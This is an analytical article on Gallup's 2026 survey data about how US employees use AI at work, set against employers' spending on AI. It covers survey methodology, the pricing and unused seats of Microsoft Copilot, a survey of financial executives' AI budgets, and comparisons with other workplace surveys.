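# Corporate AI Spending and Employee AI Use in Gallup's 2026 Data

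## The April 2026 reports and the Gallup survey behind them

Many American employers now give their staff AI tools, for work such as drafting text, summarizing documents and generating ideas. Whether the staff then use them is a separate question, and the polling company Gallup puts it to a large sample of US employees every quarter. On 13 April 2026 the news site Semafor reported on the latest round of that survey in an exclusive, *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (2026), by Rachyl Jones. The article runs to a few paragraphs and a chart, and its main claims are these:

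- Companies have spent billions of dollars rolling out AI to their workforces, yet adoption "still lags across major economies".
- Nearly half of the workers who do not use AI have ethical objections to it or worry about data privacy and security.
- Employees also mentioned fear of being replaced and a feeling of being unprepared.
- Executives' efforts to address employees' common concerns "have fallen short".
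- Of the employees who do use AI, 65% report positive outcomes on their work, but only 21% call it transformational.

These claims are not equally well supported. Jones gave no figure or source for the billions, and a survey of employees is a poor way to measure what employers spend. The phrase about major economies also goes beyond the data, since Gallup's February survey covers only people who work for organizations in the United States. The claim about executives is an inference, because Gallup asked employees why they do not use AI but did not ask what their executives had tried and whether it worked.

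Gallup's own two articles on the survey, both by Andy Kemp, have a different emphasis. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* opens by reporting that, for the first time in Gallup's measurement, half of employed adults said they used AI in their role at least a few times a year. Most of the article concerns hiring, layoffs and productivity in organizations that have adopted AI. The companion piece, *AI in the Workplace*, covers non-use. It divides employees into "adopters and holdouts", with holdouts defined as people who have access to AI at work but rarely or never use it. Even this article discusses managers' support and the fit between AI and existing workflows before ethics and data security.

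Two news organizations covered other parts of the findings. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* focused mainly on rank. Where employers make AI available, 67% of leaders use it at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). In the Associated Press article *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed a social worker who uses AI regularly and expects it to replace him, and a contract administrator who would rather make her own PowerPoint slides.

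The AP report is also the better guide to why non-users avoid AI. It put their most common reason first, a preference for working the way they already do, which Jones left out. Jones listed fear of replacement among the reasons for not using AI, but O'Brien and Sanders wrote that it was less of a reason than the others. They treated it mainly as a worry of the whole workforce, 18% of whom think it at least somewhat likely that new technology will eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025.

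### Who answered, and what Gallup asked

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed adults between 4 and 19 February 2026. All of them belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. Gallup recruits members by dialing random telephone numbers or drawing random postal addresses, and nobody can join uninvited. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, which people may join through an advertisement or a customer list. Gallup points out that the pollster then cannot know the probability that any given person ends up in the sample. Without that probability, the pollster has no firm basis for generalizing the answers to the whole country.

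Panel members completed the February questionnaire online. Some groups respond more readily than others, so Gallup weights the answers. If college graduates are over-represented, for example, each graduate's answer counts for a little less. *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page where Gallup keeps its running figures, lists gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region as the characteristics it adjusts for. The targets come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey.

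The design is sound by the standards of survey research, but it has two weaknesses for measuring AI use. The weighting accounts for region but not for occupation, industry or employer size, all of which probably matter more for AI use. Also, only about 80,000 of the 100,000 panel members can be reached by email for a web survey. The rest are presumably less comfortable with computers, so leaving them out may overstate AI use somewhat. Weighting by age and education will correct part of this, though it is hard to say how much.

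The central question asks how often employees use AI in their role. The answers run from daily through a few times a week, a few times a month and a few times a year, down to once a year or not at all. Gallup groups them:

- **Total users** use AI a few times a year or more (50% of employees in February).
- **Frequent users** use it a few times a week or more (28%, including the 13% who use it daily).
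- **Infrequent users** use it a few times a month or a few times a year, which leaves them about 22%.

"Total users" is a broad category that includes both an employee who asked a chatbot for help three times last year and a programmer who works with an AI assistant all day. "Non-users" can also include people who have tried AI. About a quarter of the non-users with access to AI told Gallup that they had used it at work and had not found it helpful.

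All of this is self-reported and depends on what people take "AI" to mean. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that when Gallup tested questions for a different survey in four countries, participants generally thought of chatbots and often left out search tools and business systems with built-in AI. If American employees read the workplace question the same way, some of the people Gallup counts as non-users work with AI every day without thinking of it as AI.

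### "Integrated" and "available"

Gallup distinguishes organizational adoption of AI from AI availability. For adoption, employees say whether, to the best of their knowledge, their organization has implemented AI technology or tools "to improve organizational practices". In February, 41% said yes. Availability means that the organization makes AI tools available to its employees. An employer can have either without the other. A warehouse company might use AI to forecast stock but give its packers no AI tools. Another firm might buy chatbot licenses for its employees and change nothing else.

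Kemp used both, for different findings, so the percentages in the April coverage refer to several different groups of people:

| February 2026 figure | Group of which it is a percentage |
| --- | --- |
| 50% total users, 28% frequent users | All US employees |
| 41% organizational adoption | All US employees |
| 67% of leaders and 46% of individual contributors are frequent users | Employees in each role whose organization makes AI available |
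| 43% ethically opposed to using AI; 43% concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | Non-users whose organization makes AI available |
| 65% say AI has improved productivity and efficiency | Employees whose organization has integrated AI, whether or not they use it |
| 21% call the effect on their productivity "extremely positive" | Leaders who use AI at least a few times a year |

Several of Semafor's figures differ from this table. "Nearly half of the workers who aren't using AI" should read "nearly half of the non-users who have access to it." The two 43% figures are for separate reasons, so the share of non-users who gave at least one of them is probably higher. The 65% figure is not specific to AI users, and the only 21% in the text of Kemp's articles is the leaders' rating of their own productivity, not a measure of transformation.

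Gallup measures organizational adoption as a share of employees, not organizations, so employers with more workers count for more. On its page of running figures, Gallup reports that 49% of employees said in August 2026 that their organization had integrated AI, but a few lines later it describes the same figure as "49% of U.S. organizations".

The adoption series also has a break in the third quarter of 2025, when Gallup added a "don't know" option to the question. Before that, employees who didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI had no way to say so. Gallup therefore warns that results from that quarter onward are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The 41% for February 2026 can be compared with the 38% for the previous quarter, but a comparison with 2024 would mix a change in employers with a change in the questionnaire. The remaining 59% in February 2026 includes employees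 who did not know as well as those who answered no.

### How precise the figures are

For the full sample Gallup gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. If the 23,717 respondents were a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level for a share near one half would be

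1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 23,717) ≈ 0.0064, or 0.64 points.

Gallup's margin is wider mainly because weighting makes some answers count more than others, which adds noise. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is the variance of the actual estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Here it is about (0.9 / 0.64)², or 2, so the survey is about as informative as a simple random sample of 11,900 people, which is still very large for a poll.

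The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. For a subgroup of 2,000 people, it would be 2.2 points in a simple random sample and about 3.1 with the same design effect. Suppose the non-users with access and the infrequent users with access each numbered 2,000. The 18-point difference between them on ethics (43% against 25%) would then far exceed its margin of about 4.4 points. But among the non-users, the 3-point gap between those who prefer their present way of working (46%) and those who cite ethics (43%) is too small to rank the two reasons with confidence. Even in the full sample, the rise in daily use from 12% to 13% in one quarter, which Axios reported, is close to the limit of what the survey can detect.

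Kemp's text does not give the number of non-users with access to AI, but the published percentages set an upper limit if the four roles Kemp lists cover everyone. Frequent users are 28% of all employees. In organizations where AI is available, they make up at least 46% of every role. So there are at most 54 other employees for every 46 frequent users in those organizations, and the others are at most 28 × 54/46, or about 33%, of the workforce. That is roughly 7,800 respondents. This figure includes infrequent users, so the number of non-users must be lower.

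The same arithmetic limits the size of the supposed gap. About half of all employees fall below Gallup's threshold for total users, but at most a third of all employees can be non-users with AI available to them. So at least a third of the people who do not use AI at work, and probably a good deal more, either have no AI tool from their employer or do not know of one. Gallup's figures on reasons for not using AI leave these people out.

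### The World Poll module on AI

Semafor's article ended by announcing that Gallup and Microsoft, a large seller of AI tools to employers, were adding questions on AI to the Gallup World Poll. They would present the project that same day at Semafor World Economy, the news site's own conference. The World Poll dates from 2005 and, according to Gallup's *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership*, covers more than 140 countries with over 95% of the world's adults. The new questions might eventually supply the international evidence that the article's opening lacked.

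The survey behind the April reports is separate from the February one and has its own questions. Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup tested drafts on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. An abstract definition of AI confused participants, so the final version names common uses and familiar tools. Gallup first asks respondents whether they have heard of AI, and those who have not skip the remaining questions. Testing also showed that "daily" was too coarse as a top category, because people who used AI once a day differed strongly from those who used it many times a day. The module therefore separates these two groups, unlike the February workplace figures.

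Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) presented the first results for Gallup in September 2026, covering 37 countries. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Most of the coverage was about how people felt about AI. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reported that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

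Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, wrote that a median of 43% of people used AI tools daily. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because Begeek gives Singapore's 46% as the highest daily share of any country in the study, with China at 35% and Canada at 29%. The 43% appears to be the share who had ever used AI, since ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents never had.

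The daily figures do not settle Semafor's claim about major economies either. Gallup told Gault that an employed person counts as a daily user if they use AI every day for work or for personal reasons, so the figures can include workers who never use AI for their jobs. The data also do not yet cover all the major economies. The September release did not include India or Australia, and Diego-Rosell said he had not seen results from Germany or France.

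## What employers spend on AI for their workforces

When Jones wrote that companies had spent "billions of dollars" on AI for their workers, the phrase could have covered three kinds of spending:

- Technology companies build data centers and fill them with chips.
- Employers pay for AI tools, through subscriptions, usage fees and AI features in software they already buy.
- Employers pay for the rollout: training staff, connecting AI to company systems and redesigning work around it.

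Only employers' spending on AI tools and their rollout should be compared with Gallup's figures on employee use. An employer buys a license for its staff to use, and if nobody uses it, the money is wasted. Data center spending is a poor match because data centers also serve consumers, software companies and AI developers, in many countries and for years. Including it would also count some money twice, because technology companies expect employers' subscriptions to pay for part of the construction.

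The distinction matters because spending on data centers is much larger. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors for their 2026 capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines). The total was $720-740 billion, with over $210 billion of it spent in the third quarter. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same forecasts for Amazon (about $220 billion) and Microsoft (about $170 billion). These figures are probably accurate as totals because they come from the companies' reports to investors, but they include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

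News coverage often mixes employers' spending on AI with technology companies' own AI spending. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot* compared Microsoft's sales of AI licenses with $37.5 billion the company had spent "on AI tools", which appears to be its capital spending for a single quarter. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) moved directly from Gallup's February results to Alphabet's AI budget. Neither comparison is much help in judging whether employers are getting their money's worth.

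### A survey of 734 financial executives

The best evidence on ordinary employers' AI budgets comes from a survey of 734 senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, conducted around the end of 2025. Economists at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, who declared no financial conflicts, report the results in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The paper's May 2026 revision describes AI adoption as "widespread but shallow".

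Most of the respondents belong to the panel of The CFO Survey, which the three institutions run every quarter. The rest came from two business networks and Duke's alumni. In the March version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues report a response rate of 24% for the whole panel and 45% among executives who had answered at least one survey in the previous two years. The median firm had 118 employees, and 22% of firms had at least 500, the paper's threshold for a large firm.

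The executives reported how much their firm had spent on AI in the past 12 months and how much they expected it to spend in the next 12. They chose from brackets ranging from $0 to "over $5 million", and those in the top bracket then gave a rough amount. About 59% of firms had spent something in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. Median spending was $2,000 in 2025, and the median expected for 2026 was $35,000.

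| Expected AI spending in 2026 | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 employees or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median per firm | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median per employee | $357 | $258 |
| Firms expecting to spend over $1 million | about 1% | about 31% |
| Share going to subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Share going to internal development | 24% | 31% |
| Share going to hardware | 7% | 13% |

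The last three rows are based on only 183 responses, and the whole table describes plans made around the turn of the year. Baslandze and colleagues found that the panel's past forecasts of sales, prices and wages were fairly accurate, but AI budgets are newer and probably harder to predict.

The means are far higher than the medians. The average firm expected to spend $8.3 million in 2026, which across 700 answers comes to about $5.8 billion. So "billions" is correct even for this one sample. But the standard deviation is $153.5 million, and

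$153.5 million × √699 ≈ $4.1 billion,

which is the spread that would result if one firm planned to spend about $4 billion and all the others comparatively little. The real distribution may be less extreme, but a handful of firms must account for most of the money. It would be a mistake to scale this average up to the whole economy.

The medians per employee give a cruder but more stable estimate. Baslandze and colleagues expect AI to reduce US employment by 501,836 jobs in 2026, which they say is less than 0.4% of the workforce. That implies a workforce of more than 125 million people. At $258 to $357 per employee, employers would spend roughly $32-45 billion a year. The true figure is probably higher, since medians don't reflect how much the heaviest spenders spend. The estimate is about a twentieth of what the four technology companies plan to spend on capital projects worldwide.

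The survey's spending figures are hard to compare with employee use. They include robots, customer-service chatbots and data centers, which aren't tools for office staff. They also don't separate tools from rollout, because the category for subscriptions includes consultants, employee training and data preparation. Internal development (24% to 31% of spending) is mostly a rollout cost, so rollout accounts for at least about a quarter of the budget and perhaps much more. The figures probably leave out the working hours employees spend learning the tools, since a finance department would normally record those as ordinary wages.

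Among firms that spent nothing on AI in 2025, 42% of executives said the technology was too immature. Equal shares (36%) cited untrained workers and privacy, and 33% cited uncertainty about what AI can do. Some of these concerns resemble those of the non-users in Gallup's data, but these executives control the budget.

### Renting AI instead of buying it

Economists use the term *capital deepening* for an increase in the amount of capital, such as machines and software, behind each worker. Baslandze and colleagues estimated how much of AI's effect on productivity comes from it, using a standard decomposition:

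growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + a residual.

Here α is the weight of capital in production, set between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the sector. The residual is everything else, including greater efficiency, better products and higher prices. Capital deepening accounted for about 15% of the productivity growth that executives attributed to AI. In the information-technology boom of the 1990s, by contrast, capital deepening contributed about as much as the residual.

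Most firms subscribe to AI and record the fee as a running cost. *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' summary of the survey, describes this as "renting intangible capital from upstream providers". Subscribing limits how long a gap between spending and use can last, because a firm can cancel idle subscriptions at renewal but would be stuck with servers it had bought and didn't need.

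Executives in the survey said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated an implied productivity gain by subtracting AI's reported effect on employment from its reported effect on revenue. This gain was smaller, at 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026, with expected gains above 2% in finance and high-skill services.

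Baslandze and colleagues think the direct answers are higher because the benefits take time to show up in revenue. As support, they note that the direct figures for 2025 roughly match the implied figures for 2026 in every sector. Their explanation seems plausible, but the 2026 figures come from the same executives' expectations, so the match could also reflect optimism about spending they had approved. The paper lists optimism among its caveats.

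The typical firm's gain is also easy to overstate. The May revision gives median implied gains for 2026 of 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones, but these figures are almost certainly means. Weighted by the number of small and large firms, they average to the overall mean of 1.8%, whereas the March version lists the overall median as zero. At least half of the firms therefore expected no positive gain on this measure.

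Spending more on AI was only modestly associated with larger gains. The main difference was between firms that invested in AI and firms that didn't. Among firms that invested, gains were larger where executives considered product development or reaching customers an important reason to invest. An emphasis on cutting labor costs made no clear difference. These are correlations, and they explain little of the variation between firms. Large firms expected most of the job losses, while small firms expected to add a few workers.

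### Paid seats, and how many people use them

Vendors' sales figures offer another way to estimate spending on tools. The most detailed are for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Employers buy it by the seat, a license for one employee. TechRadar reported 15 million paid seats early in 2026. By July there were over 30 million, according to the transcript of a Microsoft earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company's products and licensing, put the previous quarter's count at 20 million.

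Copilot seats have grown rapidly from a small base. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats in October, so 30 million Copilot seats would be 6.4% of the total. Microsoft didn't update the Copilot count that month. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company instead announced that daily users had grown nearly 50% in a quarter, without saying how many there were.

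Directions on Microsoft lists the price at $30 per user per month and says many customers get 20% to 40% off. At list price, 30 million seats would cost $10.8 billion a year. If every customer got 40% off, the seats would cost about $6.5 billion a year. So employers worldwide are spending billions of dollars a year on this one product.

It is much less certain how many of the seats are in regular use. Chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams", and Microsoft reported that new customers now reach "high usage" within days. But Microsoft counts usage as high when more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a given month, and Gallup would class someone who opens Copilot once a month as an infrequent user. Microsoft also has an interest in choosing flattering measures.

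Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* reported a far lower figure. Citing enterprise surveys, it said that only 20% to 30% of licensed seats are used in a given week. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (2026) gave the same range, citing an industry report. The two articles probably rely on the same source, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The figure predates the jump to 30 million seats, and it can be compatible with Nadella's claim if Microsoft averages engagement only over people who use Copilot.

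Better evidence that idle seats are a problem comes from inside Microsoft, which has little reason to invent it. Holmes reported in *Microsoft Offers Training Funds for Copilot AI Customers* that Nadella and his deputies had warned that many employees at large paying companies were not using Copilot's features very much. Microsoft responded in part by offering some large customers money for employee training, and it is now placing 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers to help build AI systems. When a vendor covers some of these costs, employers' budgets will understate the full cost of the rollout.

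Seat counts also miss employees who use AI without a paid license. Windows Latest notes that Copilot Chat, a free version included with eligible Microsoft 365 subscriptions, gets plenty of use. Microsoft now sells Copilot as part of a package called E7 that includes security and management software, so it is hard to say how much of the price is for AI.

### The cost per frequent user

Suppose an employer buys Copilot for 1,000 employees at the list price. It pays $360,000 a year, or $360 per employee. If only 300 of them are frequent users, the employer pays $1,200 for each of those. In general,

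cost per frequent user = price per seat ÷ share of licensed employees who are frequent users.

| Share who are frequent users | Cost per frequent user per year, list price | With a 40% discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $1,800 | $1,080 |
| 30% | $1,200 | $720 |
| 46% | $783 | $470 |
| 67% | $537 | $322 |
| 100% | $360 | $216 |

The 20% and 30% rows use the range that Digital Trends reported for weekly use. The 46% and 67% rows use Gallup's February shares of frequent users among individual contributors and leaders whose employers make AI available. Weekly use is a slightly looser standard than Gallup's "a few times a week", and Gallup's respondents may be using an AI tool other than the one their employer pays for. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) gives Gallup's share for the whole workforce as 30% in the second quarter, which would be too low here because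 it includes people without access.

Rollout costs per frequent user increase in the same proportion. If the employer also spends $100 per employee on training and 30% become frequent users, that adds $333 per frequent user. This calculation somewhat understates the tool's value, though, because it leaves out any benefit to infrequent users.

AI licenses can be worth buying even when the cost per frequent user is high. If that cost is $1,200 a year, each frequent user has to generate $100 of value a month to pay for their own license and the idle ones. If an hour of their time costs the employer $50, saving two hours a month would cover the licenses, though not the training.

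The licence price also helps explain what "shallow" means in the executive survey. The median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on all AI, less than the list price of one Copilot seat. If 54% of that went to subscriptions, services and training, it would buy full-price seats for at most 39% of the staff. This estimate is rough because it combines medians and averages, and discounts would buy more seats. But it suggests that many large employers had not budgeted for a paid assistant for everyone, so some of their employees would lack access to one even if they were willing to use it.

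### How usage-based pricing changes the sum

When an employer pays a fixed price per seat, an employee who never opens the tool costs as much as one who uses it all day, so each unused seat raises the cost per frequent user. Pure usage-based pricing removes this effect because the employer pays only for use.

Microsoft is moving to a mix of per-seat and usage-based pricing, which it calls "per-seat-plus-consumption". In July 2026 it added usage-based billing to Copilot Cowork, a tool that carries out multi-step tasks. Millward reports that usage-based billing was to be on by default from 1 December for Copilot Business, the version for small and midsize firms, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Firms can adjust the limit, including to zero.

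If each frequent user adds $20 a month in usage fees to the same $360 seat, a figure chosen only for illustration, an employer with 30% frequent users pays $432 a year per employee, or $1,440 per frequent user. If the share doubles to 60%, the cost per frequent user falls to $840, but the total bill rises to $504 per employee. Under the old pricing, the employer could encourage everyone to use the tool more and pay nothing extra. Now a successful rollout costs more than a failed one, so the finance department may start to discourage use that the training department has been promoting.

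The waste also becomes harder to see, because an employer can find idle seats by checking who has logged in, but to find wasteful use it has to judge whether the work was worth the fee. Nadella told analysts that he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", meaning running up AI use that does them no good. As AI agents take on longer tasks, a few employees can generate most of a company's bill, so its AI spending could grow quickly while the share of employees who use AI stays the same.

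## How many workers use AI, and whether use trails employers' rollouts

In 2023, 21% of American employees told Gallup they used AI in their role at least a few times a year. By August 2026, the share was 53%. Gallup published the early figures in *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (2025). Kemp added later quarters in *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026), and Gallup keeps the latest numbers on a page of running figures.

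| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users | Organizational adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | – | – |
| Q2 2024 | 27% | about 10% | 4% | 33% (old question) |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 44% (old question) |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
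| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

The 2024 row is the least certain. Its 27% is the 2025 figure minus the 13-point rise that The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reported for that year. The 10%, the share of employees who used AI at least weekly, is a rounded figure from Gallup's Kate Den Houter.

All the net growth in AI use since the second quarter of 2025 has been in frequent use. Frequent users rose from 19% of employees that quarter to 32% in August 2026, while infrequent users made up 21% at both points. Many occasional users probably began using AI more often and about as many newcomers took their place, though Gallup's totals don't show how individuals' use changed. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 49% of employees said they never used AI in their role, which leaves only about 5% who used it once a year or less, too rarely to count as total users.

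The rise in total use from 52% to 53% in the summer of 2026 may be sampling error, but the rise in frequent use from 30% to 32% is probably real. If every survey has February's margin of error of 0.9 points, the margin for a change between two surveys is about 0.9 × √2, or 1.3 points.

### Ahead of employers or behind them

In February 2026, 41% of employees said their organization had integrated AI. More employees (50%) used AI at least a few times a year, but fewer (28%) used it frequently.

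In every survey since August 2025, total AI use has exceeded organizational adoption, and frequent use has trailed it. Total use led adoption by 8 points in August 2025 and by 4 points a year later, while the gap between adoption and frequent use grew from 14 points to 17. Most of the change came in the second quarter of 2026, when organizational adoption rose 6 points and both measures of use rose 2.

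Gallup has described employers as lagging employees on AI, and employees as lagging employers. Kemp wrote of the second quarter that organizational adoption had previously been lagging the growth of individual use. On its page of running figures, Gallup reports the opposite, an "integration-adoption lag" in which 49% of organizations have begun integrating AI but only 32% of employees use it regularly. Both statements can be true, because Kemp compared growth rates and the page's figures are levels. The lag Kemp described was slight, though, with organizational adoption rising four points between August 2025 and February 2026 while total and frequent use each rose five.

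Which threshold to use depends on the purpose. Frequent use is the better measure of whether an employer's money is well spent, because a monthly license brings little benefit if the employee opens the tool three times a year. To see whether employees are avoiding AI altogether, total use is more informative. Daily use produces the widest gap (49% against 16%), but many useful tools would fail that standard, since plenty of people need a spreadsheet only on some days.

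### What the 49% and the 32% have in common

Gallup's "integration-adoption lag" compares two shares of all US employees. Because that group includes people whose employers have no AI, the 32% figure understates the rate at which employees take up the AI their employers offer.

Subtracting one figure from the other produces the opposite error. If every frequent user worked for an organization that had integrated AI, then 32/49, or 65%, of the employees in those organizations would be frequent users. That is an upper limit, since some frequent users work elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of employees in organizations with AI were frequent users, and 10% of all other employees:

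0.49 × 55% + 0.51 × 10% ≈ 32%.

These numbers fit Gallup's totals just as well, and they would mean that 45% of employees in organizations with AI were not frequent users, rather than the 35% obtained by subtraction. Kemp's February figures for employers that make AI tools available are better for judging take-up. At those employers, frequent use was lowest among individual contributors, at 46%, so roughly half of the employees with access were frequent users.

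Some employees use AI without knowing of any rollout by their employer. In February, the share of employees who used AI was 9 percentage points higher than the share who said their organization had adopted it, so at least 9% used AI without reporting adoption. The true figure must be higher, because some employees in adopting organizations never use AI. Kemp suggested, about an earlier survey round, that people who use AI without reporting adoption either use personal tools or don't know about their organization's AI strategy.

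The 49% figure is also less certain than it looks. In the second quarter of 2026, one in five employees did not know whether their organization had integrated AI. Even if everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the share who worked for an adopting organization could have been anywhere from 47% to about 67%. Employees furthest from the decisions are the least likely to know. In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors didn't know, compared with 7% of leaders.

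Kemp argued that the second-quarter jump reflected growth in adoption, not just greater awareness, because the share of unsure employees had stayed the same. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since the share would also stay the same if some employees learned about their employer's AI while an equal number became unsure.

Gallup has also changed how it reports the figure. Tech.co's *Poll*, citing Gallup, reported that 48% of employees said their company had adopted AI as of August 2025. Kemp's article gives 37% for the same month, with 40% saying no and 23% unsure. Gallup probably left out the unsure employees at first, since 37/(37 + 40) is 48%. Measured on the same basis as the 49% for August 2026, organizational adoption rose 12 points in a year. Comparing the 49% with the earlier 48% would wrongly suggest that adoption had barely changed.

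A rough calculation can also adjust for the 2025 change in the question, which added a "don't know" option. In May 2025, before the change, 44% said yes and 56% said no. Three months later, yes had fallen by 7 points and no by 16. If adoption itself hardly changed between the two surveys, about 30% of the unsure had previously guessed yes. Adding that share of the roughly 20% who were unsure in 2026 would raise August's 49% to about 55% on the old question. Organizational adoption would then have risen about 22 points since the second quarter of 2024, compared with 26 points for total use and about 22 for frequent use. On this estimate, employees' use has kept pace with employers' adoption for two years, and most of the gap in frequent use already existed in 2024.

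### The GenAI Adoption Tracker

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a survey series similar in purpose to Gallup's. They began it in August 2024 and have repeated it every quarter, as they explain in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The survey covers only people aged 18 to 64 and only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or similar content. Employed respondents answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

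*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the share of respondents who said they used generative AI for work rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the last year of that period it rose 10 points, close to the 12-point rise in Gallup's total use. The earlier figures match less well. Gallup's total rose from about 27% to 40% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, but the generative AI share rose only from 33.3% to 35.1% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, with a dip in between. Perhaps some of Gallup's early growth came from people learning to call their tools AI. That would have less effect on answers to a question that names generative AI.

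The tracker also measures how much of the working week involves AI, which Gallup's question about frequency can't do. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) gives these results for the second quarter of 2026:

- 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024.
- Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours.
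- It saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours.

To measure time saved, Bick and colleagues ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). Averaged over all workers, the saving is 2.2% of a 40-hour week, or 53 minutes. If past-week users work the same hours as everyone else, they used generative AI for about 6.4 hours each and saved about 2.2 hours. Few people can judge accurately how long a task would have taken without AI, so the time saved is much less certain than the share of users.

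Nearly half of workers use generative AI for their jobs, but about 94% of work hours don't involve it.

### Why other surveys give such different numbers

In the last months of 2025, estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 20% to 46%. The lowest came from the Pew Research Center, which reported in October that roughly one in five workers used AI on the job, according to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026). The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found that one in four workers had used generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported. But the Census Bureau's household survey of March 2026 found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

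| Survey | Date | Who counts as a user | Share of workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | Published October 2025 | Used AI on the job | about 20% |
| Federal Reserve | October 2025 | Used generative AI on the job | 25% |
| GenAI Adoption Tracker | November 2025 | Uses generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Gallup | Q4 2025 | Uses AI in their role a few times a year or more | 46% |
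| Census Bureau | March 2026 | Has used AI at work for any of 11 tasks | 55% |

The Census Bureau's approach encourages the most yes answers. The bureau read out specific tasks, such as searching for information or writing instructions, which helps people remember occasional use. Its examples of AI also included voice recognition and virtual agents. It set no time limit, so someone who only tried a chatbot once in 2023 still counts. Of the people it counted as AI users, 30% had not used AI in the previous week.

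The survey results differ much less when the questions cover a definite period. Among the Census Bureau's users, 24% had used AI every day in the previous week and another 46% had used it on some days but not all. About 13% of all workers therefore used it daily and 39% at least once. Gallup found 13% daily use a month earlier, and the tracker's past-week figure was 39% two months later. The definitions of AI differ a little, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that most of the disagreement between the surveys comes from occasional users.

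The Federal Reserve's 25% is harder to explain, because its survey asked about the same technology as the tracker a month earlier and got a figure 16 points lower. The questions' exact wording and the way each survey found its respondents are more likely causes than the tracker's age limit, which can't explain the gap because fewer than one in ten US workers is over 64. Pew's lower figure may also reflect wording, since people who use AI only occasionally may not think of themselves as using it on the job.

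Gallup's own studies don't all agree either. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, based on a two-year study by Gallup and two other organizations. That is lower than Gallup's 32% for August, even though "at least weekly" should be an easier standard to meet than "a few times a week". In March 2026, the radio station WCBM cited Gallup figures for total use of 41% in the private sector and 43% in the public sector in *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*. Both are below the 46% Gallup had reported for all employees. Different survey dates probably explain some of these discrepancies. Figures from different Gallup studies are best not combined in one trend line.

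The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) follows three survey series on generative AI use at work. As of November 2026, Gallup's and the tracker's were still rising toward 50%, but the third, by Hartley and colleagues, had fallen.

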